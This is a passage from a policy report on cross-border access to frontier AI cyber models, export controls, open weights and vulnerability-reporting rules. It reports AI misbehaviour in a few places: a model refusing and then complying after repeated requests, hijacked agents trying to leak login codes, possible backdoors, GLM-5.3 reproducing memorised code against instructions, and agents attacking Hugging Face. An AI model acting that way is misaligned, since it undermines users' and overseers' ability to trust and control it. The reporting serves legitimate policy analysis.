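| Security review of foreign investment | In force; the state used it against the Manus deal |
| Official approval for foreign capital in Moonshot | Reported order to one company |
| Registration before export of the 40 listed technologies | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| Export licences for the largest and highest-ranked models | Draft; comments closed on 15 November 2026 |
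| Export ban for models trained on sensitive national data | Draft; comments closed on 15 November 2026 |
| Law allowing the state to confine frontier models to China | Reported discussion among scholars |

### What a download changes

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and later published its weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. If the Lisbon hospital has a copy on its own servers, neither government can switch it off remotely, and the hospital's code and logs can stay in the building. The same is true for the Chinese-owned router maker in Munich that Anthropic's ownership rule excludes. Moonshot cannot alter or retire the copy either, which helps a security team that has built its procedures around one model.

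An attacker who downloads the same model gets the same benefits, without the developer's filters and monitoring. The refusals trained into a model can also be weak. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied, without needing to alter the weights.

Britain's NCSC reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen significantly since September. According to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), the attackers combined tools meant for authorised security tests with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services. None of the flaws they exploited was new. Keeping weights private would have blocked only the use of open models, though no provider can catch attackers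 who use them.

Z.ai, another Beijing developer, tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. In August, the company announced that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models. Two weeks is a short time for repairing software, since even flaws already under attack stay unpatched for longer on average, by the figures Mosk cites.

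A downloaded model also becomes outdated. The hospital's copy does not improve when the developer builds a stronger model, and the developer or the state may decide to keep that stronger model closed. Alibaba said in September that it plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the draft's threshold. An old model can still translate letters well, but one used to find security flaws loses much of its value once attackers have a better model.

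### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch and before Moonshot released the weights. They ran ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and gave the model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each at The Last Ones, the simulated company network.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. Those scores include credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 did not reach the most dangerous stage, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on about 20. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the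 two most reliable closed models had completed it six and seven times.

The institutes called these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The Last Ones is an easy target, so one success in ten is evidence of danger to small, weakly protected networks but not to a well-run bank.

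The American models also ran with their outer filters off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The test therefore compares maximum ability fairly but is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer gets. Without an approved account, the hospital's engineers would use GPT-5.5 with its filters on, and in OpenAI's own example the public version refused to write an exploit. A weaker model that will write one may be more useful to them when they only need to prove that a flaw is real.

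### How far behind are open models?

Before it tested Kimi K3, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The low end comes from a set of 70 short tasks. With five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The high end comes from The Last Ones, a simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to them. CAISI separately found GLM-5.2's cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's four-month figure.

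These estimates could not show whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. The first evidence came within weeks of the Kimi K3 assessment, from GLM-5.3, which appeared four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Kimi K3's complete failure at this stage is therefore an outdated guide to what open-weight models can do.

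Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason for some caution about its results. It also reported a success rate of about 14% for its own model, far below the roughly half that UK AISI and CAISI recorded for the best closed models, which suggests that the two tests used different settings or counted success differently. The near-tie between the two models is therefore more informative than either percentage.

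Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found more uneven results. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model might do worse on a hospital's private software, which it has never seen. Irregular had seen closed models do the same thing, so the finding casts more doubt on the benchmark than on the comparison between open and closed models. In other tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly output remembered code after Irregular had explicitly told it not to, which is worrying in an agent that a hospital might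 let into its network.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks model capabilities, has published a newer estimate of the lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the cyber performance of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Across all abilities, Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged only four months since January 2026. But a few months can matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy network, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which came four months later, solved it every time.

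### Open weights as insurance

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries that could be refused access by American companies or officials use open weights as one layer of protection, alongside negotiated access, shared regional computing and basic security. They judge the open-weight option to be "at once more capable and more politically exposed than is commonly assumed".

There is already some evidence that open-weight models work in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used them to defend itself, according to The Decoder.

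Price is another attraction. AISI estimated that one attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But these estimates use the developers' advertised prices for models on their own servers, and a hospital that pays those prices gives up the independence it wanted from running a downloaded model itself. Low prices can also mislead. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that in CAISI's 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini matched or beat DeepSeek V3.1 and cost about 35% less once the testers counted retries.

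Running the largest models independently takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, so the model must be spread over many AI chips. Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Smaller models need less hardware. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, and in one of Anthropic's tests it combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

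A national cyber agency could probably host such a model for its hospitals, but a single clinic could not easily do so. The host also takes over work that the developer of a closed model would do. This work includes access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Downloading the model also does not remove dependence on foreign hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models.

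The model may be unsafe to use. Yadav notes that published weights do not reveal the training data or methods, so a buyer cannot rule out a hidden backdoor and has exchanged one dependency for another. Hijacking is a more ordinary risk. When CAISI testers tried to hijack agents in 2025, DeepSeek R1 attempted to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of cases, against 4% for American models. Those results concern older models, and the American government has an interest in discouraging the use of Chinese ones, but any defender would want to run the same test before connecting an agent to a live network.

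Relying on Chinese open-weight models carries political risk from both Beijing and Washington. Beijing could stop the next release, and Shivam notes that Indian businesses building on DeepSeek and Alibaba models already face that uncertainty. Yadav expects Washington to scrutinise countries that adopt Chinese models widely, as it did with Huawei's network equipment. A downloaded model still protects a country well against a sudden cut-off like the one in June, when a model a few months behind the best would have kept a security team working. It protects much less well against several years of exclusion, because the copy becomes outdated and the country needs someone else's permission to replace it.

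Governments have mixed the options in different ways:

- **Singapore** is building its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to RUSI. A minister told parliament in May that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume it would always have early access to frontier models.
- **Chile's** president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February 2026. RUSI lists it among the projects of countries that accept being some months behind and invest in skills and their own data.
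- **Britain** has close ties to the American developers, yet an industry group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model there.

All three are general AI projects. They give some indication of how governments view dependence, but they are not evidence that open models protect networks as well as restricted ones.

### Do American limits mainly help Chinese suppliers?

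RUSI argues that the more Washington restricts access in the name of security, the more other countries will turn to open models, many of them Chinese. It notes that Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A government that saw Fable 5 become unavailable in one evening has a good reason to keep a copy of another model.

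But Chinese suppliers were growing quickly before the limits began. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, Chinese models rose from under 2% of weekly use in October 2024 to over 45% by April 2026, according to Yadav. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only that month, and the export-control letter came in June. Price better explains most of that growth. DeepSeek V4, for example, cost about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch models, so the figures probably overstate the Chinese share among hospitals and ministries.

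When an American company refused someone access, another American company could be the first to benefit, as OpenAI was while Europe waited for Mythos. In July, Kimi K3 could not have replaced Mythos for writing exploits, but GLM-5.3 came much closer by late August. The argument is therefore stronger for future restrictions than it was for those of the spring.

The available figures do not show that American limits were the main reason foreign governments adopted Chinese models. The limits gave them an extra reason to adopt models that were already attracting customers with lower prices. A proper test would compare the growth of Chinese models before and after June in countries that lost access, but the OpenRouter figures stop in April. Beijing's decisions could also outweigh the American ones. A strict version of the October draft would deny the best Chinese weights to customers who sought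 them because of American restrictions.

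## Whether competition explains the divergence

By October 2026, the two countries that build the strongest models had both moved towards controlling who could use them abroad. Rivalry is the obvious explanation, and it has shaped American policy for years. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington came to combine two aims in 2022: helping American companies stay ahead in AI, and slowing China down through export controls. Applied to access, the argument runs as follows:

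1. A frontier model gives the country that has it a temporary advantage.
2. Sharing the model shortens that advantage.
3. Rival states cannot trust each other's assurances.
4. Each state therefore makes its own access rules.

### Testing the premises

The leading developers have an advantage that lasts for months. Gordon (2026) reports in Fortune that one Chinese developer placed itself three to six months behind the frontier. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that open models lag by six to nine months. Both figures are close to the lags that AISI and Epoch AI measured on cyber tasks.

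The value of a few months' lead is less clear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about much more powerful systems than today's, notes that losing a race is far less frightening if the winner does not gain a decisive strategic advantage. No published test of Mythos or Astra comes close to showing that either would give a country such an advantage. A short lead can justify delaying access while defenders patch their systems, but it is a poor reason for excluding a country for years.

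Whether sharing a model shortens the American lead depends on who gets it and in what form. A rival with the weights would catch up at once, while one with an ordinary account could try to copy the model by distillation. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that American officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might do this. An account for a hospital in Lisbon would shorten the lead only if someone stole or resold the account. Withholding the model did not preserve the lead for long. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview in China, yet within about four months GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at building complete exploits in Anthropic's own tests. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

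Distrust between Washington and Beijing plausibly explains some of the divergence, but many of the differences in access rules are between allies. Another article in Tech Policy Press attributes the American controls partly to suspicion that Chinese groups would use American models against critical infrastructure. No one seriously suggests that Washington fears a cyber attack from an ally such as Portugal, and British and American testers worked together on Kimi K3 in July. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* describes a contest over access that also runs between Washington and its allies. In that contest, it is mostly the allies who have doubts, because they are unsure whether American supply will last.

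Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. The premises give a state a reason to withhold its models from a rival, but not to adopt different rules from its allies. The United States, Britain and the EU could restrict Chinese access under one common rule.

### An illustrative game

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much depends on the losses caused by withholding access. Two states each have a frontier model and decide whether to let defenders in the other country use it.

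| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B shares, A gets 4 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 2 by withholding and 1 by sharing. Whatever B does, A does better by withholding. The same is true for B, so both withhold and get 2 each, although both would get 3 by sharing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Distrust matters less than the argument assumes, because A would do better by withholding even if it fully believed B's promise to share. Only an agreement with a penalty for withholding would change A's choice.

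*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a similar result for an AI arms race by assuming that states care about relative capability. In its formula, a state's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. If ψ is 0.5, help that raises the rival's capability by 10 points lowers the helper's security by 5. Between friendly states ψ should be close to zero, so this reason for withholding help largely disappears.

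The game so far leaves out the software that both countries use. Suppose a state that withholds its model also leaves flaws unrepaired in foreign software that its own hospitals depend on. This harm, *c*, reduces the withholder's payoff. Withholding now yields 4 − *c* and sharing yields 3 if the other state shares; if it does not, they yield 2 − *c* and 1. Withholding is still better in both cases when *c* is 0.5 (3.5 against 3, and 1.5 against 1), but sharing is better in both when *c* is 1.5 (3 against 2.5, and 1 against 0.5). Once *c* exceeds 1, each state should share out of self-interest, even if it expects nothing in return.

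Distrust matters more if the payoffs are slightly different. Suppose there is no repair cost, but a state that withholds alone gets only 2.5 because its rival soon catches up. Each state then prefers to share if the other shares and to withhold if the other withholds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) discusses researchers who see the race to superintelligence as this kind of trust dilemma, and calculates the costs at which racing or pausing would serve a state's interest.

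Nobody has measured the cost *c* for frontier models. It may fall on clinics and water companies, and the officials who decide to withhold access may ignore it. The game has only one round, so neither state can punish the other later. It also leaves out intermediate options, such as granting access to allies but not rivals, or sharing after six weeks. Governments are the only decision-makers in the game, although companies own the models.

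The game also does not easily explain China's behavior. Chinese developers published capable weights while American companies restricted theirs, and in the game the state that shares alone does worst. The Chinese developers presumably gained something the payoffs leave out, such as customers and influence. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers and companies focus more on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than on reaching human-level AI first. The two countries may therefore have different goals.

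### Control of the hubs

Most countries have no frontier model to withhold, so they are not players in this game. The theory of network control in Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes their position better. It starts from the observation that global networks tend to concentrate, because new users join the services that already have the most connections. A few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic, and many of them are in the United States. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency, but a government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

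Besides legal power over the hub, a government needs institutions able to use that power. The EU had potential leverage over SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange transfers. But EU financial regulation was so fragmented that the EU could act only when its members agreed unanimously, at American urging. The United States used internet companies to gather information on a huge scale, but in 2019 it had no institution that could make those companies cut off other countries.

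Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a few products and the cloud services that run them. They read the June directive as closing a chokepoint. The directive is also a sign that export law may now give Washington the power it lacked over internet companies, if the courts accept that remote use is an export. The panopticon effect is also possible, since American authorities might be able to demand Anthropic's and OpenAI's records of requests from foreign cyber agencies.

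Farrell and Newman's theory does not fit AI perfectly. Banks stay with SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a hospital can change models even if no one else does. AI is concentrated mainly because training is expensive. Farrell and Newman say a state will struggle to exploit a diversified market such as oil, which has no single point of control, and open weights make AI somewhat more like oil. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that others will get round any single point of control, although its evidence is about chips. The theory is also better at explaining who can cut off access than why a government decides to do it.

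### Encryption, GPS and COCOM

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the present controls with three earlier ones. One dates from the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to stop adversaries from communicating securely. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared free software and industry pressed for change. By 2000 the United States had dropped most of the restrictions. Open weights spread just as easily, which suggests that AI will also get past controls.

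Encryption software runs on an ordinary computer, while Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. A copied model also falls behind as newer ones appear. Controls on AI could therefore last longer than those on encryption. Even if the controls eventually failed, a country shut out for a year or two would suffer.

Satellite navigation is a closer parallel to Europe's position. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe and China responded by building their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, while Russia revived its older one, GLONASS. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Europe built Galileo despite its decades-long alliance with Washington because it could not be certain that the GPS signal would always be available.

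GPS helps explain why allies want their own AI, but not whether they can build it. The engineers of Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, had a fairly stable target, whereas a frontier AI developer has to spend more every year just to keep its place. AI also differs from GPS in that a question typed into a model reveals something about the user to the model's owner, while a satellite's owner learns nothing about the people who receive its navigation signal.

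COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, counts against the argument that rivalry produces separate rules. During the Cold War it coordinated Western restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc, so rivalry produced a common policy. COCOM's members made much of that technology themselves, and American restrictions would have achieved little if a German or Japanese firm could have made the sale instead. Today Washington can restrict the leading closed models without any ally's help. This suggests that rivalry leads to unilateral rules mainly when one country controls the supply. COCOM also dealt with machines and blueprints, which a buyer keeps after delivery, whereas access to a closed model is a service the seller can stop within hours.

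### Politics, law, risk and trade

If competition with China had been the main reason for the June directive, the Commerce Department should have controlled every comparable American model for as long as the lead lasted. Instead, it controlled two models from one company and relented after 18 days. GPT-5.5 remained available throughout, and AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes it as comparable to Fable 5. The government was also allowing chip sales to China, a combination that Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress calls "a gift to China" in Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*.

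Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models fits these facts better. The Stimson Center warns that a government can use export controls and model reviews to discipline a company as well as to improve safety. AI Frontiers finds it plausible that officials wanted to keep Fable 5 from everyone, including Americans, and used export controls to do so. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the Council on Foreign Relations believes this leaves the government with "ad hoc legal contortions". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile.

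Domestic politics may well explain why the directive came in June and why it applied to Anthropic. It less convincingly explains the pressure on a second developer two weeks later, and it does not explain the rules in the EU, the UK or China.

Those rules are mostly older than the models that made cyber access so valuable. China's measures for generative AI and Britain's testing body both date from 2023, and the EU's AI Act from 2024. Compliance Week contrasts China's early controls on release with the American ones, which Washington assembled from three mechanisms within a month. When Mythos appeared, the EU used an existing product law, Britain its existing team of testers and the United States its existing export law. Differences in law therefore explain the form of the rules better than competition does, though competition does more to explain why governments began to use or extend them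 in 2026.

Governments also disagree about the danger, enough that they would write different rules even if they were not competing. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that Chinese policymakers and companies who discuss "AI safety" mostly mean existing problems such as content rules, model filing and American chip controls. Opinion is divided within the West too. A CEPA article argues that the American debate exaggerates the risk, while Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak.

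The remaining possible explanation is trade protection. The Business Standard column says that most of the recent trade restrictions imposed in the name of security were in fact mercantilist. The June directive does not fit this pattern well, because it stopped an American company from selling its product. The column also interprets China's turn towards export limits as a sign of real security worries, since Beijing had been using cheap models to extend its economic power.

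A better example would be the limits on Chinese open-weight models that Washington was reportedly considering in July. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a group that included Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta published a defence of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite to policymakers. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers if their cheapest competitors disappeared, though that doesn't make their security arguments wrong.

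### From lost access to sovereign AI

Foreign customers had to react to the shutdown whatever Washington's motives were. Farrell and Newman had predicted that the more a state exploits its hubs, the more others will try to avoid them. Fortune (2026) reported soon after the shutdown that potential customers, especially in Europe, saw a need for fallback options. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The European Commission wrote in its July action plan that Europe must "develop its own sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities" (quoted in Sevenard and Cook).

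However, sovereign AI programmes were already common, so the shutdown strengthened an existing trend. Europe has also built less than its statements suggest. Before June, the EU had scaled down its plans for large AI computing centres and repeatedly delayed a law on cloud and AI development.

The difficulty is the cost of keeping up. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a country that spends $100 million on a run today would have to spend about $580 million in two years to hold the same position. Older capability quickly becomes cheap, so a determined state can usually afford last year's model, though an attacker may have a newer one. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance roughly every eight months, so after two years the same performance would take only an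 eighth as much.

Hardware and power are further obstacles. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5. Even rich countries have remained dependent on others: about 70% of the sovereign AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller states to give up on frontier training and buy the parts of sovereignty they can afford:

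| What a state can control | Approximate cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden loss of a foreign model |
| Data, and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Needs that the market ignores |
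| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use a model |

Domestic computers and skilled staff matter most for cyber defence. An open-weight model on domestic machines, though weaker than the strongest models, would be enough for much of the daily work, including sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. The same model would give a country what Woodward and Rogoyski call "a floor, not parity" in finding new flaws in router software before attackers do. They also think a poor country would almost certainly get more protection from spending on basic security than from training a model.

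Europe could also make itself harder to cut off by hosting more of the data centres American developers need, which would give Washington more to lose from a ban. AI Frontiers points out that these developers are short of computing power. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. But Europe's high energy prices and slow planning make it difficult to host more data centres, and commercial interests did not prevent the June shutdown.

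Sovereign programmes also bring new rules. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology. A state that wants control over its data will write its own law on who may audit an AI system, and a state that funds a testing body will probably want developers to use it. If ten countries each want their own tests and do not accept each other's results, a developer could face ten tests of the same model.

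The models may also start to differ between countries. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will move towards letting different countries have different versions of the same American system. A hospital in Lisbon that had bought a weaker version could then learn little from a British test of the full one, and Portugal would have good reason to demand its own test.

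## Conflicting rules on vulnerabilities, incidents and model security

Several governments already require makers of software and connected devices to report the same flaw or attack, which creates the same problem that ten national tests would create for a model developer. A company can usually obey all of these rules with extra paperwork. The rules do more harm when they let one government learn of a flaw weeks before anyone else or stop defenders from sharing what they know.

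### What starts the clock

*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) describes the duties in China's vulnerability rules, which took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that provides a hardware or software product must check a suspected flaw as soon as it learns of it, arrange a fix, and report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. It must also tell the supplier of any faulty component. A company that refuses to correct a breach risks a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists the rules as in force and shows no later amendment, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still gives the two-day deadline.

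China's two-day reporting duty falls on the vendor, which has to know about a flaw before it can file. Press accounts sometimes go further than the rules, as when the Tribune's *What the PHP flaws tell us about China's cyber defence environment*, published in November 2026, describes the state as receiving a flaw before the vendor does. The rules only encourage independent researchers to report flaws, both to the vendor and to four state platforms. Researchers must not publish a flaw before the vendor has acted unless the authorities agree, and they must not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the vendor.

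The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and its main security requirements start on 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines for a manufacturer that learns of an "actively exploited" vulnerability: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents, such as an attacker taking over the channel that delivers security updates. The final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

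The European reporting trigger is much narrower than the Chinese one. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a manufacturer must report a newly found flaw only if there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it maliciously. The reporting period begins once the manufacturer is reasonably certain of this, after a prompt initial assessment. The duty covers products already on sale in September, and according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. The manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for flaws, but a customer's complaint about one can start the reporting period.

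In the United States, disclosure of product flaws is still largely voluntary. The main federal reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), concerns attacks on operators. It provides for operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The 72-hour rule is still not final, according to the Tribune, so operators do not yet have to meet it. Narrower rules already apply. *Defragmenting international cybersecurity regulations* (Evans and Noro, 2026) lists deadlines of one hour for federal agencies, 24 hours for pipelines and railways, and four business days for public disclosure by listed companies.

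### One flaw in three markets

Suppose a router maker in Shenzhen has its main European office in Munich and sells the same router in China, the EU and the United States. On 1 March, a security firm in California uses an AI model to search the router's software. The model finds a flaw in the login page and writes a working exploit, which the firm sends to the manufacturer that day. Nobody has attacked the router yet.

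The Chinese duty starts at once, and the manufacturer has until 3 March to report the flaw to the ministry. The EU requires no report, even though a working exploit exists, because its rules exclude exploitation for benign purposes such as authorised testing, according to Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The manufacturer could contact a European agency directly, but it could not volunteer the information through the EU's new reporting platform, which will accept voluntary reports only in a later phase, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). No general American duty applies.

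Before a patch exists, the security firm, the manufacturer and the Chinese ministry all know about the flaw. The AI developer may also have the exploit in its logs, since Anthropic and OpenAI normally keep the requests of users with special cyber access. European and American agencies and the clinics that use the router don't know about the flaw unless someone chooses to tell them.

On 20 March, a customer in Portugal reports an intrusion, and the manufacturer confirms that the attacker used the flaw. It must send the EU an early warning by 21 March and a fuller notification by 23 March. If it releases a patch on 30 March, the final report is due by 13 April. It files all three with Germany's computer security incident response team (CSIRT), because its main European office is in Munich. The German team passes them to its counterparts wherever the router is on sale, and ENISA normally gets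 a copy at the same time. The manufacturer must also notify affected users, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* notes.

The German team can delay sharing in exceptional circumstances, under conditions set by *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026). A delay might be sensible if another team's systems were insecure, but it would leave Portuguese hospitals dependent on a decision made in Germany.

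| Event | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an unexploited flaw | Manufacturer files with the ministry within two days | No mandatory report | No general federal duty |
| Attackers start to use it | The earlier filing duty still applies | Manufacturer reports within 24 and 72 hours, then after a fix | Disclosure by the manufacturer remains largely voluntary |
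| The attack seriously disrupts critical infrastructure | Operator reports within one hour | Operator gives an early warning within 24 hours under the NIS2 directive | Operator would report within 72 hours once the federal rule is final |

The manufacturer in the second row may face conflicting legal duties. The EU requires it to describe an unpublished flaw to German and EU bodies, while the Chinese rules restrict sharing such details abroad. Duan and Xie list that restriction under people and organisations that discover or collect flaws, not under product providers, which suggests that the manufacturer is allowed to report. But a manufacturer with its own research team also discovers flaws, so the restriction could still apply to it. The conflict would be harder to avoid in the fuller notification at 72 hours than in the 24-hour warning, which can be little more than a list of the EU countries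 where the router is on sale.

Foreign defenders also worry that China learns of vulnerabilities early. The Tribune reports that Chinese databases listed about 1,400 vulnerabilities before their public disclosure, and that one of the databases is linked to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Critics argue that the two-day rule supplies that service with unpatched flaws. The early listings are consistent with that suspicion, but they do not show that anyone used the flaws for attacks.

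A second objection holds even if the ministry's intentions are good. When the rules came out, Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounty programmes, warned that other countries would want to steal a collection of unpatched flaws. Her main fear, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, was that other governments would copy the requirement, as the EU has partly done. An independent guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), calls the European platform an "extraordinary target" for the same reason. However, the EU requires reports only of flaws that at least one attacker already has, so a thief would gain less from its platform than from the Chinese one.

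A real case from 2026 followed a similar course. In August, a Californian security firm used an OpenAI model to find a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. The firm told PHP's developers, who worked quietly on a fix. Che reports in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* that attacks began in October, just before the developers could announce the fix. A week after the disclosure, the United States had patched over a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4%.

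Those figures are weak evidence that telling the state early does little for repairs, because the case is a poor test of China's rule. PHP is an international open-source project, and its developers may never have had to file anything with the Chinese ministry. About 75% of the PHP installations that researchers could identify in China ran legacy software, according to The Tribune, and the oldest versions will never get an official fix. The European duty did not bind PHP's maintainers, because it does not apply to the organisations that look after open-source software until December 2027.

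### Threat data that cannot cross a border

Defenders also need information about attacks in progress, such as the address an intruder connected from, the account used and the commands run. Data-localisation laws, which require organisations to keep certain data inside a country, can stop defenders from combining this information across borders.

Suppose one security firm protects a hospital in Shanghai and a clinic in Lisbon. An attacker tries a router exploit in Shanghai on Monday and in Lisbon on Tuesday. If the firm's analysts can see both networks, they can use Monday's logs to block Tuesday's attack. But China in principle requires operators of critical infrastructure to store their data in the country, according to Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy. If the hospital's logs must stay in China, the firm can put analysts in both countries, but neither group will see the whole attack.

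European privacy law restricts some of the same data in a different way. Login names and network addresses can identify people, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets conditions for sending personal data abroad. Evans and Noro count 16 countries to which such data can go without extra safeguards. To send it elsewhere, the firm needs another legal basis, usually a contract, which is easier to arrange before an attack than during one.

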